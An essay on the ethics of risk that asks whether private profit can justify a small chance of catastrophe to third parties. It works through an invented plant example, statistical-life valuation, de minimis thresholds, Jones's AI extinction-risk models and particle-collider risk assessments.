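# Private Gain and Small Risks of Catastrophe to Third Parties

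## The question, its terms and a worked example

The ethics of risk is the branch of moral philosophy concerned with when one person may put another in danger. Many of its cases involve only a few people, such as a driver who endangers a pedestrian. Harder cases involve activities that earn their owners a great deal of money and will almost certainly hurt nobody, but carry a small chance of killing or ruining a very large number of outsiders. Examples include nuclear power, banking and, more recently, the development of artificial intelligence. The dispute is over whether the profit can justify the danger.

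The worked example is an invented plant that earns its owners $2 billion a year. Each year there is a 1 in 100,000 chance of an accident that kills all 1 million people who live nearby. Those people get nothing from the plant, not even jobs or cheaper electricity. The firm that runs it has $5 billion in assets, which is the most that anyone could collect from it after an accident. With real plants, engineers have to estimate the odds of a disaster, often for equipment with no long record of use, and the neighbours usually get some benefit. Leaving those complications out makes it easier to see how far the profit alone goes towards justifying the risk.

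Running the plant is a case of *risk imposition*, which means doing something that raises the probability of harm to another person, whether or not the harm occurs. The residents are *third parties*, people exposed to the risk who do not run the activity or invest in it and have not agreed to it. A *catastrophe* is a single event that harms a very large number of people at once, so ten thousand separate car crashes are not a catastrophe. The owners' $2 billion is *private gain*, the benefit kept by those who run or own the activity. *Social benefit* is the total benefit to all people, including the owners, and the example does not specify it. It is well above $2 billion if customers in another region would have paid far more than the plant charges them, but may be close to zero if the plant merely takes business from a safer competitor.

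*Expected harm* is the size of a harm multiplied by its probability, which for the plant comes to ten deaths a year. Many specialists call this product "the risk". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) lists five common uses of the word, including the unwanted event, its probability, and this product. The last use entered risk analysis with the Reactor Safety Study of 1975, and some analysts now regard it as the only correct one. It is awkward for the plant because it makes a 1 in 100,000 chance of a million deaths the same "risk" as ten certain deaths. Using "risk" for the probability and "expected harm" for the product keeps the two cases distinct.

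An owner might object to the word "imposition" because the residents contribute to the danger by living where they do. If they all moved away, the accident would kill no one. *Risk and Rights* (Steigleder, 2012) recounts a similar point made by the philosopher Stephen Perry, who drew on the economist Ronald Coase. Steigleder keeps the one-sided term because people in the residents' position are often fully entitled to be where they are, and the other party's conduct creates the danger and so raises the question of permission.

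### Why a risk needs a justification when no harm follows

Suppose the plant runs for forty years and closes without an accident, as it has a better than 99.9 per cent chance of doing. It is not obvious that the owners have then done anything to the residents that they ever had to justify.

Oberdiek (2012), in *The Moral Significance of Risking*, asks why putting people at risk can be impermissible, a question he thinks lawyers and philosophers have mostly skipped. Negligence law defines what makes a risk unjustified, which assumes that putting people at risk is the kind of conduct that can be impermissible. He concentrates on "pure" risks, which never turn into harm, because in those cases the answer cannot be that somebody got hurt.

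It is hard to deny that some pure risks are wrong. Maheshwari (2024), in *A unificationist approach to wrongful pure risking*, uses a version of a familiar case. Bill finds Joe asleep, puts a gun to his head for fun, and pulls the trigger, with a one in six chance that it fires. The gun does not fire, but Bill still acted wrongly. Parr and Slavny (2019), in *What's Wrong with Risk?*, hold that the wrong lies in imposing the risk, whatever the outcome. The plant's case differs because Bill takes a much higher risk of killing someone, picks out a particular man, and gains only amusement. Bill's case shows that a risk can be wrong even when nobody is hurt, but it leaves open whether the plant's risk is wrong.

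According to most explanations, Bill does wrong because the exposure to risk is itself bad in some way. Claire Finkelstein argues that a risk is already a harm, because it frustrates a person's preference not to be in danger. Oberdiek appeals to autonomy, which requires a range of acceptable options. A trap on a path takes away the option of walking there safely, even if no one ever steps in it, and on this account the plant takes away the residents' option of living safely at home. Other writers locate the wrong in a loss of freedom, in the breach of a right not to face risk, in the disappointment of legitimate expectations about how others will behave, or in domination. Domination fits the plant fairly well, since a million lives depend on how carefully one firm maintains its machinery.

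Rowe, in *Can a risk of harm itself be a harm?* (2021), argues against the idea that exposure to a risk is itself a harm. In one of his cases, Beth aims a revolver at Adam, who is sitting on a park bench, unaware of her. She reasonably believes that one of the six chambers holds a live round, but she has loaded a blank. The risk exists only in Beth's mind, and her belief cannot make the bench unsafe for Adam in the way that a trap makes a path unsafe. Rowe argues that the idea also fails when the risk is objective. Suppose a lottery machine with twenty balls will fire a real gun at Adam if number 13 comes up, and a perfect predictor knows that 13 will not come up. A guardian of Adam's interests who had this information would pay nothing to remove the risk.

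Rowe thinks Beth wrongs Adam without harming him. His argument matters more for compensation than for whether the owners may run the plant. Many people hold that victims can claim compensation only for harm, and on that view, if Rowe is right, the residents near the accident-free plant could claim nothing for forty years of exposure. The argument does little to help the owners defend their decision to run the plant, because they have no perfect predictor and, like everyone else, must decide without knowing whether an accident will happen.

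Maheshwari's own, simpler proposal is that risking a killing is wrong because killing is wrong, even when no one is killed. The natural answer to why Bill should not have pulled the trigger is that he could have killed Joe. Maheshwari adds that the more wrong an act is, the more wrong it is to risk it. Her account can therefore at least allow that risking a million deaths is graver than risking one. By contrast, if the complaint is only about lost options, a resident seems to have the same complaint whether the accident would kill only her or the whole town, since either way she has lost a safe place to live. Maheshwari's reason against imposing a risk is still only *pro tanto*, meaning that other reasons can outweigh it, and her account gives no way to measure how much profit would do so.

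The owners could also argue that they owe the residents nothing because a risk of 1 in 100,000 is too remote to reduce their autonomy. Oberdiek concedes that not every risk reduces autonomy, since a trap in a remote forest takes nothing from someone who spends her life in the city. The comparison looks weak, though, because distance keeps the city dweller safe from the trap, and the residents live next to the plant.

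### Why nobody can ban all risk

No society could keep to the simplest rule about exposing others to risk, which is to forbid it outright. Under that rule, anyone with a right not to be killed would also have a right that nobody make her death even slightly more likely. Driving raises the chance of death for everyone else in town, scaffolding can fall on people in the street, and a pan left on a stove can set fire to the flat next door. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that so strict a right would make human society impossible, and Steigleder, who defends rights against risk, agrees that an unqualified one is implausible. Philosophers call this the problem of paralysis, and it lies behind Robert Nozick's question of how slight a probability of harm still violates a right.

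Letting people waive the ban would not make it workable, because any resident could still veto any driver, and vice versa. The reference article *Risk Ethics* calls the result a "society of stalemates", in which a few objectors could also block industries that everyone needs.

Most people would condemn a driver whose driving carried a 1 in 10 chance of running over a pedestrian, but would accept one whose chance was 1 in 1 billion. *Risk Ethics* uses this example to argue that standard moral theories have trouble explaining why the cases differ or where the line between them falls. The article finds a cut-off based on probability alone implausible because it ignores the benefits. Consent also seems to matter for some risks and not for others. McCarthy's *Rights, Explanation, and Risks* (1997) starts from the observation that people may impose certain risks only on those who agree, and other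 risks without asking. A theory therefore has to specify which risks people may impose, and on whom.

### How the plant differs from familiar risks

So the owners can start to defend the plant by saying that everybody puts others at risk and that an accident here is very unlikely. Whether this defence works depends on how closely the plant's risk resembles the risks people already accept. It could differ from them in its probability, the size of the harm, who gains, and who bears the risk.

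| | Probability | Harm if it happens | Who gains | Who bears the risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The plant | 1 in 100,000 a year | 1 million deaths at once | The owners | Residents who get nothing |
| Ordinary driving | Tiny on each trip | Usually one death or a few | Nearly everyone | Nearly everyone |
| Public vaccination | Small for each person | A serious reaction in one person | The person vaccinated, and people around her | The person vaccinated |
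| A gamble with one's own money | Whatever the gambler accepts | Loss of the stake | The gambler | The gambler |

The first variation changes only the plant's annual probability of catastrophe. Hardly anyone would accept profit as a justification if that probability were 1 in 10, but at 1 in 1 billion the owners' case begins to resemble the careful driver's. The low probability therefore counts in the owners' favour, but it cannot be their whole defence, because a million people would still be exposed to a risk of death for somebody else's income.

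If the odds are restored but the accident would kill one resident instead of all of them, the owners resemble a haulage firm whose lorries pass through a town where it has no customers, which most people tolerate. The size of an accident also affects how much people can learn from it. Safety engineers tested air bags on dummies of many body weights before car makers introduced them on a large scale around 1990, but the bags still injured a considerable number of people, most of them slightly. The engineers then studied real accidents and made such injuries much rarer and less severe, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts. Nobody could learn this way from the plant in the original example, because its first accident would kill the whole town.

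Ordinary driving also differs from the plant in that drivers put each other at risk, while the residents impose no similar risk on the plant's owners. The encyclopedia's entry suggests that exchanging risks may be part of what makes a risk acceptable, provided the exchange belongs to a fair system that works to the advantage of the person exposed.

Changing who gains makes a large difference. If the odds and the million possible deaths stay the same but the $2 billion goes to the residents, each receives $2,000 a year. The question is then whether the residents are getting a good bargain, which they could debate among themselves. A public vaccination programme is somewhat similar. It exposes many people to a small chance of a serious reaction, but it also protects the people who take that risk. The manufacturer makes money too, but nobody needs to mention that to defend the programme.

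Finally, suppose the accident would destroy the owners' fortune but leave the residents unharmed. The owners would then be gambling with their own money, and their taste for risk could settle whether the gamble is worth taking. One person would swap a 50 per cent chance of €100 for a certain €30, another would insist on €60, and neither has to justify her choice. The owners' taste for risk can't settle the matter in this way when the loss falls on other people. Who bears the loss matters to most people, but it makes no difference under the theory that *Risk Ethics* calls expected utility maximization, under which the right action is the one with the highest total when each outcome's value is multiplied by its probability. Under that theory, exposing oneself to a danger is morally the same as exposing someone else to it for the same purpose.

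No one in these cases intends the harm. This leaves aside the separate issue of how intending harm differs from risking it, as when someone throws a brick at a person rather than off a roof without looking.

### The narrow question and the wider one

*Risk Ethics* sets out two principles that would each decide the plant's case quickly. Under the individualist principle, a person may be exposed to a risk only if that same person gets a benefit that outweighs it. The plant fails this test because the residents get nothing. Under the collectivist principle, the benefit may go to anybody, so the owners' $2 billion counts, and the plant may run if the total benefit is large enough. *Risk Ethics* regards both principles as untenable when pushed to the extreme, because the individualist one lets a minority stop almost any project and the collectivist one leads to neglect of individual rights.

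Between these extremes, the narrow question is whether private gain alone can justify the risk, when the owners keep the $2 billion and the residents have neither agreed nor received anything. The wider question is whether private gain can justify it when combined with the consent of the people exposed, compensation for them, or a social benefit well beyond the owners' own gain. A person could hold that no sum kept by the owners would justify the risk, and still let the plant run if it made a medicine that saved thousands of lives a year.

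## Weighing expected harm against expected gain

The owners can argue that the plant does far more good than harm, which is a stronger defence than pointing out that everybody puts others at risk. They can support this claim with the arithmetic that governments use to judge safety rules, which converts the expected deaths into money and compares the result with the profit.

### What a small risk of death is worth

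The *value of a statistical life* is the money people accept or pay for small changes in their risk of death, scaled up to one death. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has long used it to assess pollution rules, and EPA's *Mortality Risk Valuation* gives an example with the same odds as the plant's. Suppose that 100,000 people would each pay an average of $100 to lower their risk of dying in the coming year by 1 in 100,000. Together they would pay $10 million and could expect one fewer death among them. The $10 million is not what anyone would pay to save a particular person from certain death. The name can suggest otherwise, and in 2010 the agency proposed a different one.

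Economists estimate the value of a statistical life from choices people make, such as how much extra pay workers take for dangerous jobs, or by asking people directly. Some of the estimates rest on old research. EPA's default is $7.4 million in 2006 dollars, which Resources for the Future's *Rethinking the Value of a Statistical Life* traces to 22 studies that the economist W. Kip Viscusi reviewed in a 1992 book. The agency adjusts the number for inflation and income but had not added new research since 1997. The Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) gives a figure of $14.2 million for 2025.

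At $10 million a life, the plant's ten expected deaths a year are an expected loss of $100 million. The gain is $2 billion, twenty times as much, so the plant passes. The exact value of a life hardly matters here, because the Transportation Department's figure raises the expected loss only to $142 million, and the plant would fail only if a life were worth more than $200 million. The odds of an accident matter more. A million deaths at $10 million each come to $10 trillion, so the plant would fail if the yearly chance of an accident were above 1 in 5,000, and engineers could easily be wrong by that much.

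Putting a price on the residents' lives, which some people object to, often helps to defend restrictions on industry. *The EPA is changing how it considers the costs and benefits* (Borunda, 2026) quotes a Harvard pulmonologist, Mary Rice, who puts the benefits of the US Clean Air Act at more than thirty times its costs. In January 2026 EPA stopped assigning a dollar value to the health gains from cutting fine particles and ozone, saying the estimates were too uncertain, though it says it still considers those gains. Richard Revesz, an environmental lawyer at New York University, told Borunda that the gains are easier to ignore without a dollar figure, because industry's costs still have one. Viscusi, in remarks that Carrier Management (2026) printed, warned that giving up such statistics would undermine the rationale for all health and safety regulation. Refusing to price the deaths therefore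 does not obviously help the residents, as long as the owners can still cite their $2 billion.

### The same weighing in law and policy

US negligence law has its own version of this calculation, which comes from a federal appeals judge, Learned Hand. Hand (1947), in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co*, dealt with a barge that broke loose in New York harbour in January 1944, struck a tanker's propeller and sank with its cargo of flour. Tugs close by could have kept it afloat, but the man in charge of the barge had been ashore for 21 hours and nobody was aboard to notice the leak. The question was whether the barge's owner should have kept someone there. Hand's answer depended on the probability that the barge would break away (P), the loss if it did (L), and the burden of taking precautions (B). Someone who leaves out a precaution is liable when

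B < P × L.

The court decided that the owner should have had a man aboard during daylight working hours and made the owner bear part of the loss from the sinking.

The most drastic precaution for the plant is to close it. The formula does not require this, because closure would cost $2 billion a year to prevent an expected loss of $100 million. But the owners would be negligent if they left out a backup cooling system that cost $30 million a year and halved the chance of an accident, because it would prevent $50 million of expected loss. The formula thus allows the plant but requires every precaution that is worth its cost. It fits the harbour better than the plant, because money can replace a barge and its flour, and everyone in the dispute made a living from the harbour's traffic. The formula does not take either of these facts into account.

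Policy analysts give another reason for comparing totals. EPA explains that when total benefits exceed total costs, those who gain could in principle compensate those who lose and leave everyone better off. Economists call this the Kaldor–Hicks test. The plant's owners could pay each resident $150 a year, more than the $100 at which EPA's example values her risk, and still keep $1.85 billion. The test requires only that they could do this. Whether they actually pay makes a moral difference, which is discussed later under consent.

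Official policy in the United States has required agencies to do more than check that expected gain exceeds expected harm. Ronald Reagan's executive order of 1981 told them to choose objectives that "maximize the net benefits to society", and to reach them at the least net cost. Morgan-Knapp (2015), in *Nonconsequentialist Precaution*, points out that Presidents Clinton and Obama reaffirmed the approach. Suppose the owners could move the plant to an empty valley for an extra $60 million a year. The present site has a net benefit of $1.9 billion, but the valley's would be $40 million higher, so a regulator who followed the order would make them move. The owners cannot defend a dangerous plant just by showing that it is better than no plant.

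### Why an owner's dollar counts, and for how much

These tests count the owners' profit in full, which may seem perverse when the question is whether profit can excuse endangering other people. The basis for counting it is utilitarianism, the theory that the right act is the one that produces the greatest total well-being, with everyone's well-being, including the owners', counting equally. A utilitarian would count the benefit an owner gets from a holiday just as she would count a doctor's, even if profits from a dangerous plant paid for it. She would not give it extra weight because the owner took the trouble to build the plant.

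A utilitarian counts well-being, however, and money measures it badly. An extra $1,000 a year might let a poor family heat its home, while a billionaire would not notice it. She therefore has to discount the $2 billion if the owners are rich. A simple rule is that an extra dollar is worth half as much to someone with twice the income, a tenth as much to someone with ten times the income, and so on. If the owners have twenty times the residents' income, that rule reduces the $2 billion to about $100 million, which no longer outweighs the expected harm.

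Wealth also affects the estimate of harm. Poor people will pay less to avoid a risk because they have less money, so the same plant would seem to do less harm among poor neighbours than among rich ones. The EPA avoids this by recommending the same value for every life, regardless of income. An analyst who follows that advice for the deaths but enters the profit at face value has adjusted for wealth in the harm but not in the gain.

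### How much weight an unlikely disaster deserves

Suppose a plant will probably kill nobody but has a 1 in 100,000 chance of killing a million people. The expected number of deaths is ten. In *A Small Chance of Disaster*, the philosopher John Broome (2013) defends this way of counting. Expected utility theory multiplies each outcome's value by its probability, so an unlikely outcome can matter more than a likely one. A house will probably not burn down, but a fire would be so bad that an extinguisher may still be worth buying. Broome criticises climate scientists for concentrating on the most likely amount of warming when their own estimates left a real chance of something far worse.

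An unlikely catastrophe dominates the calculation, however, only if its harm multiplied by its small probability still outweighs everything else. Broome compares a 1 in 100 chance that climate change kills billions with the tens of millions of deaths he expects from the warming that is likely anyway. The expected death toll from the catastrophe is also tens of millions, so it does not dominate, at least if one counts only the people it would kill. He rejects the economist Martin Weitzman's assumption that a catastrophe's badness has no limit, since a finite species on a finite planet can lose only so much. Counting the trillions of future people whom extinction would prevent from existing could change the answer. Many people doubt that failing to add people to the world is bad at all, and Broome leaves that question open.

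On this reasoning, the risk of an accident at the plant counts as much as ten deaths a year on the surrounding roads. If the plant's smoke killed fifteen people a year, the smoke would be the more serious problem. This helps the owners, since the possibility of a million deaths does not automatically outweigh their profit. But philosophers disagree about whether to judge risks by expected value alone. Broome notes that the modern form of the theory allows for risk aversion, so a person may rationally prefer a safer option even when its expected value is lower, though he thinks people should simply maximise expected goodness. Other philosophers doubt that multiplying harm by probability is reliable at all when the probability is tiny and the harm vast.

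### Jones's model of growth against extinction

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the economist Charles Jones works out how the falling value of extra money affects a gamble with everyone's life. He models how long a society should keep running artificial intelligence if it raises everyone's consumption by 10 per cent a year but brings a 1 per cent chance each year of human extinction. He chose the growth rate to be generous to the technology and says he made up the risk to illustrate the trade-off.

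One more year is worth it as long as

δ × v(c) ≤ g,

where g is the growth rate, δ is the yearly chance of extinction, c is consumption per person, and v(c) is the value of a year of life, measured in years' worth of consumption. Jones puts v at about 6 for the United States today. A life worth $10 million with 40 years left comes to $250,000 a year, and average consumption is about $40,000. Growth of 10 per cent against a risk of 1 per cent gives a ratio of 10, so the gamble is attractive at the start. It stops being attractive when v reaches 10, because people who are already rich gain less from further growth and lose more by dying.

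How soon that happens depends on the utility function, the formula that converts consumption into well-being. Jones uses a standard family of them:

u(c) = ū + log c, if γ = 1

u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ) / (1−γ), if γ > 1

The coefficient of relative risk aversion, γ, sets how fast extra consumption loses its value. The constant ū makes life better than death, which scores zero. Under the first formula, log utility, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being, without limit. When γ is above 1, well-being has a ceiling that no amount of consumption can exceed.

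Under log utility, consumption has to grow 55-fold before v reaches 10, which takes 40 years. At a risk of 1 per cent a year, humanity's chance of surviving that long is about 67 per cent, so the model implies that roughly a 1 in 3 chance of extinction is worth accepting. With γ at 2, v reaches 10 after consumption rises by only 57 per cent, which takes four and a half years and involves a total risk of 4 per cent. With γ at 3, the total risk is 2 per cent. The yearly risk matters just as much. If it is 2 per cent instead of 1, the ratio falls to 5, which is below today's value of life, so the technology is not worth using even at the outset under any of the three functions.

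Jones also considers a single gamble that carries all the risk at once. With γ at 2, the highest acceptable chance of extinction is 4.9 per cent for 10 per cent growth. It rises only to 7.1 per cent for an immediate jump to infinite consumption, because utility has a ceiling. Under log utility, any risk short of certain extinction would be acceptable for that jump. Jones finds this unappealing, and it seems a good reason to distrust log utility when the stakes are this large.

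Longer lives are the exception to the ceiling on consumption, because extra years of life are measured in the same units as the years that extinction would take away. If the technology also halved the yearly death rate, raising the average lifespan from 100 to 200 years, the acceptable risk would rise from 4.9 to 29 per cent with γ at 2, and from 1.9 to 26.5 per cent with γ at 3. Similarly, if the plant made a medicine that saved eleven lives a year, the lives saved would outnumber its ten expected deaths, and no one would need to decide what the owners' money is worth.

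In a later paper, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) takes the development of AI for granted and calculates how much to spend on making it safer. He starts from the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4 per cent of its output in response to a mortality risk of roughly 0.3 per cent. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year's output per head. His main case assumes a 1 per cent risk over ten years. It also assumes that spending could remove at most half of the risk, and that spending a full year's national output would remove a quarter of it. The best policy is then to spend 15.8 per cent of output every year. Across 10 million simulations with other assumptions, the best amount averages 8.1 per cent, but it is zero in a third of them, typically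 because the risk is low and spending does little to reduce it. Jones gives no weight to future generations in any of these figures.

The weakest part of this analysis is how much safety the money would buy. Jones does not estimate it, and his simulations let the effect of spending range from nothing to almost complete success. Still, the paper separates two decisions that are easy to confuse: whether to use a technology and how much to spend on making it safe. A technology can be worth having and still be far more dangerous than it should be, because nobody has paid for safety measures that would be worth their cost.

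### When only the owners gain

Everyone who might die in Jones's models also gets richer if things go well. With the plant, one group gets richer and another might die. Jones observes that the rich should be less willing than the poor to take such gambles, since extra money does less for them. But that gives a rich person a reason for caution only when her own life is at stake, and the plant's owners can live somewhere else.

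Jones does not work through a case like this, but his utility functions can show what difference it makes. The table below converts the $2 billion into what it would be worth if spread thinly among people with average consumption of $40,000 a year. It assumes the recipients spend the money within the year and that the residents also have average consumption. On this scale, the ten expected deaths still cost about $100 million.

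| Who gets the $2 billion | Worth under log utility | Worth with γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| The 1 million residents | $1.95 billion | $1.9 billion |
| 1,000 owners who otherwise have average consumption | $157 million | $39 million |
| 1,000 owners who already spend $2 million a year each | $28 million | $0.4 million |
| 100 owners who otherwise have average consumption | $25 million | $4 million |

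If the residents get the money, the plant passes easily under both log utility and the function with γ at 2. If 1,000 people of ordinary means own it, it passes only under log utility. It fails under both functions if the owners are already rich or there are only 100 of them. With γ at 2, a bigger profit would not help much, because an owner who starts with average consumption can never gain more than the equivalent of $40,000 a year. Even if the plant earned $2 trillion, the gains to 1,000 such owners could not outweigh the expected deaths.

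This is a serious problem for the claim that the plant "passes", but how serious depends on who the owners are. With γ at 2, about 2,600 owners of average means would bring the plant back to break-even. Many large companies have far more shareholders than that, and pension funds hold shares for ordinary savers. A utilitarian would have to know who the owners are and what they do with the money before she could say whether the profit justified the risk, since a rich owner who gave it all to a good hospital might do more for total well-being than the savers would.

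### Whether taxes can put the distribution right

Adjusting for wealth accounts for how rich the winners are, but not for whether they are the people at risk. If the $2 billion went to a million people of average means in another city, the plant would score the same as it does when the residents get it. Many people would say the two cases are very different, because in one a town bears a risk of death every year so that strangers can be better off.

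EPA accepts that a comparison of totals leaves out who gains and who loses, and that officials need other information as well. Morgan-Knapp uses himself as an example. If gas companies drilled near his home, he would face health risks and earn nothing, because his land is too small for them to want. The winners' gains could still far exceed his losses in the official calculation. Leaving out who gains and who loses matters much less when everyone is in the same position. He also describes a pollutant that gives each of a million people a 1 in 500,000 chance of fatal cancer, under a rule from which all of them can expect to benefit overall, even though about two will die.

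Economists often reply that governments should approve the projects with the largest total gain and settle who gets what separately, through taxes and transfers. Closing the plant would cost the owners $2 billion to spare the residents a loss worth $100 million. A 10 per cent tax on the profit would raise $200 million, or $200 for each resident, which is twice her share of that loss on EPA's figures. The owners would keep $1.8 billion. Both sides would prefer this to closing the plant, so a tax seems to be a better way to help the residents than a ban.

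That is a good argument for taxing the plant if the money reaches the people at risk. Ordinary tax systems go by income and ignore who lives near a hazard. If the $200 million went into the general budget of a country of 300 million people, each resident's share would be less than a dollar. Defenders of the reply can say that gains and losses even out over many projects, since someone who loses from a plant may gain from a motorway or a port. This is probably true for some people, but Morgan-Knapp notes that environmental hazards have often fallen on poor or politically weak communities that stood to gain very little, and people who lose each time cannot count on the next project to compensate them.

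The reply also implies that private gain alone cannot justify the risk, because the defence depends on taxing the owners and paying the residents.

Transfers work best when the loss is money. If a bank's gamble wipes out people's savings, a government with enough revenue can restore them afterwards. It could not compensate the residents after an accident at the plant, because everyone owed compensation would be dead. It would have to pay them every year while the plant was running, and those payments would compensate them for living with the danger without making an accident less likely.

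## When the probability is tiny, repeated or unreliable

The calculations so far multiplied the chance of an accident by the million deaths it would cause, however small the chance. The owners could object that nobody makes such calculations in everyday life. People cook on gas without working out the odds of burning down the street, and a regulator could likewise disregard remote dangers.

### Thresholds for ignoring a risk

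A *de minimis threshold* is a probability below which people treat a risk as if it were zero. Adler (2007), in *Why De Minimis?*, finds that such thresholds are widespread in US risk regulation. He counts any procedure in which an official's choice depends in some way on whether a probability is above or below a low figure. Shrader-Frechette (1985), in *Technological risk and small probabilities*, describes a popular version, which she calls the probability-threshold position. On this view, society ought to ignore any risk that gives people, on average, less than a 1 in a million chance of dying in a year. She thought most public policy on acceptable risk rested on this position, especially in the United States.

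The position has some appeal because regulators have limited time, and attention to a negligible danger leaves less for a serious one. The economics website Econlib points out that each of us has roughly a 1 in a million chance of dying in any given hour, so a yearly risk of that size adds about as much danger as one ordinary hour of life.

The plant does not qualify now, because each resident's risk is 1 in 100,000 a year, ten times the threshold. If the owners reduced the yearly chance of an accident to 1 in 2 million, a regulator who accepted the threshold would ignore the plant, although it could still kill a million people and its expected harm would be one death every two years. The regulator would also ignore a remote pumping station that exposed a single caretaker to the same odds, where the expected harm is a million times smaller. Shrader-Frechette examines defences of the threshold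 that draw on decision theory, ontology and epistemology. Her main criticism, which applies to this pair of cases, is that these defences most often fail by assuming that the size of the probability alone can settle whether a risk is acceptable.

The philosopher Derek Parfit had made a similar point in *Correspondence* (1981). He allows that it may be irrational to consider a 1 in a million chance of killing one person, but most of us do not believe it would be irrational for a nuclear engineer to consider the same chance of killing a million. Parfit was answering philosophers who wanted utilitarians to ignore tiny chances, and who concluded that a utilitarian has no reason to vote. On one estimate, a single vote had a 1 in 100 million chance of deciding a US presidential election. But the election affected 200 million Americans, which roughly offset the small chance, so voting was worthwhile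 if the better candidate's victory would benefit the average American more than half as much as voting burdened the voter.

A defender of thresholds could apply them to expected harm instead of probability, and ignore only activities that cause less than, say, one expected death per thousand years. This would still save regulators' time, and it would distinguish the plant from the pumping station. It would not help the owners, since even the improved plant's expected harm is 500 times that limit.

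Whether a risk falls below a probability threshold also depends on how people divide it up. The original plant's risk of 1 in 100,000 a year is only about 1 in 36 million a day, so it passes if the regulator applies the 1 in a million threshold to each day separately. Beckstead and Thomas (2020), in *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values*, raise the same difficulty about outcomes, since someone can always split one outcome into many slightly different ones until each falls below the threshold. A man who is certain to die this year has, on average, a 1 in 31 million chance of dying in any particular second. Nobody would conclude that his death can be ignored, but the threshold needs some further condition to rule that conclusion out. *Against the de minimis principle* presents the problem as a dilemma. Either the threshold leads people to ignore risks they should not ignore,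 even somebody's certain death, or ordinary people with limited information cannot apply it. A rule requiring them to add up every way an act might kill would avoid the first problem, but hardly anyone could follow it.

### A hundred plants for fifty years

Suppose that 100 firms each build a plant like the original one, near 100 different towns of a million people, and run them for 50 years. If accidents at different plants are independent of each other, the chance of at least one disaster is

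1 − (1 − 1/100,000)^5,000 ≈ 4.9 per cent.

| Plants | Years | Chance of at least one disaster | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.001 per cent | 10 |
| 1 | 50 | 0.05 per cent | 500 |
| 100 | 50 | 4.9 per cent | 50,000 |
| 1,000 | 50 | 39 per cent | 500,000 |

Each of the 100 owners can truthfully say that her own plant will almost certainly never have an accident. Whether she may ignore the other 99 plants depends on how she treats her own small risk. If she weighs ten expected deaths a year against her profit, she can judge her plant alone, because it adds those ten deaths whether or not the others exist. The gains add up as well, to $200 billion a year. But if every owner counts her profit and ignores the deaths because they are so improbable, together they ignore 50,000 expected deaths. Repetition is therefore an argument against ignoring small risks, but it isn't a problem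 for an owner who already counts expected deaths.

Parfit discussed a related error in a chapter of *Reasons and Persons* on "mistakes in moral mathematics". The error is to think that an act cannot be wrong because of its effects if nobody can perceive them. In his example, a thousand torturers each press a button that makes no noticeable difference to a victim's pain, but together they leave him in agony. Parfit held that each torturer acts wrongly because his act belongs to a set of acts that together cause great suffering.

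Shrader-Frechette (1987), in *Parfit and Mistakes in Moral Mathematics*, accepts Parfit's conclusion but thinks the appeal to sets of acts gives polluters an excuse. A firm can reply that the other acts in the set have not happened, or probably will not. Her example is the roughly 400,000 US servicemen exposed to fallout from nuclear tests between 1951 and 1962. Thousands of them or their survivors made claims, but courts had awarded benefits to only ten men, because claimants could not easily prove all the exposures needed to cause the damage. She would instead count the extra risk from each act as a harm in itself. Engineers reckon that one rad of radiation causes about 0.0002 cancers, and on her view whoever releases it is responsible for that much harm, whatever anyone else does.

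Rowe's objection that a risk is not itself a harm applies to this proposal. But if Maheshwari is right that risking a killing already needs a justification, the extra risk can count against the owners even if they have harmed no one. The plants are also an easier case than the fallout in that everyone would know, after a disaster, whose plant had exploded.

How much the total risk matters to a resident depends on where the plants are. If they stand near different towns, a woman who lives beside one of them for 50 years faces a risk of about 1 in 2,000, and the plants elsewhere do not add to it. If all 100 surround her own town, her risk over the same period is nearly 1 in 20. A national government is answerable to all the towns, so it has a reason to limit the total wherever the plants are. If it would tolerate no more than a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing a town in 50 years, each of the 100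 plants would have to reduce its yearly risk to 1 in 5 million. A lone plant could meet the same limit with a yearly risk of 1 in 50,000, so the risk a firm may impose would depend on how many other plants there are.

### The risk that a collider would destroy the Earth

Particle physics has an unusually clear record of how experts handled a very improbable catastrophe. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened at Brookhaven National Laboratory in the United States, some people feared that it might produce a "killer strangelet", a clump of exotic matter that would convert the planet into more of itself. Nobody had evidence that killer strangelets exist. Two groups of physicists pointed out that cosmic rays cause similar collisions, and used the survival of the Moon and the observed rate of exploding stars to set upper limits on the danger.

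Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, criticises how both groups interpreted their limits on the risk. Dar and colleagues put the chance of catastrophe over the collider's planned ten years below 1 in 50 million. Busza and colleagues derived limits from 1 in 50 billion to 1 in 100,000, depending on how cautious their assumptions were. Kent multiplies these limits by the 6 billion people then alive to show how many expected deaths they allow. The limit from Dar and colleagues rules out only more than 120 expected deaths, and the most cautious limit from Busza and colleagues rules out only more than 60,000. Busza and colleagues had also said, in the first version of their paper, that a limit of about 1 in 10,000 left "a comfortable margin of error", but they withdrew the remark after Kent objected.

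Dar and colleagues also made a mistake about repetition. They wrote that the collider would be safe to run for 500 million years, which is 50 million ten-year periods. A risk of 1 in 50 million in each period would make the destruction of the Earth more likely than not over that time.

These figures are upper limits, and the real risk may well have been zero. Busza and colleagues thought the theoretical case against strangelets was convincing without them. Kent leaves that case aside and asks whether the limits alone would be reassuring. He argues that anyone who relies only on a limit should be willing to go ahead if the risk were exactly that high. He doubts that any government would have approved an experiment that was certain to kill 120 members of the public, and a risk-averse person should regard a 1 in 50 million chance of killing everyone as at least as bad. The leader of the panel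 at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, called it "absurd" to multiply the probability by the world's population, but Parfit's example of the engineer suggests that it is not.

Kent's other comparison is with British rules for storing nuclear waste, which allowed at most a 1 in a million yearly chance of an accident that kills about five people. Scaled up to the world's population, the same standard allows a yearly risk of killing everyone of at most about 1 in 10^15. If future generations count, he gets 1 in 10^22. The plant's owners would have to reduce their risk to 1 in 200 billion to match the waste rules. This standard seems far too strict to apply to everything, and Kent grants that it ignores an activity's benefits and might stop some worthwhile experiments. His comparison does show that the physicists were tolerating much more expected harm than regulators in a neighbouring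 field.

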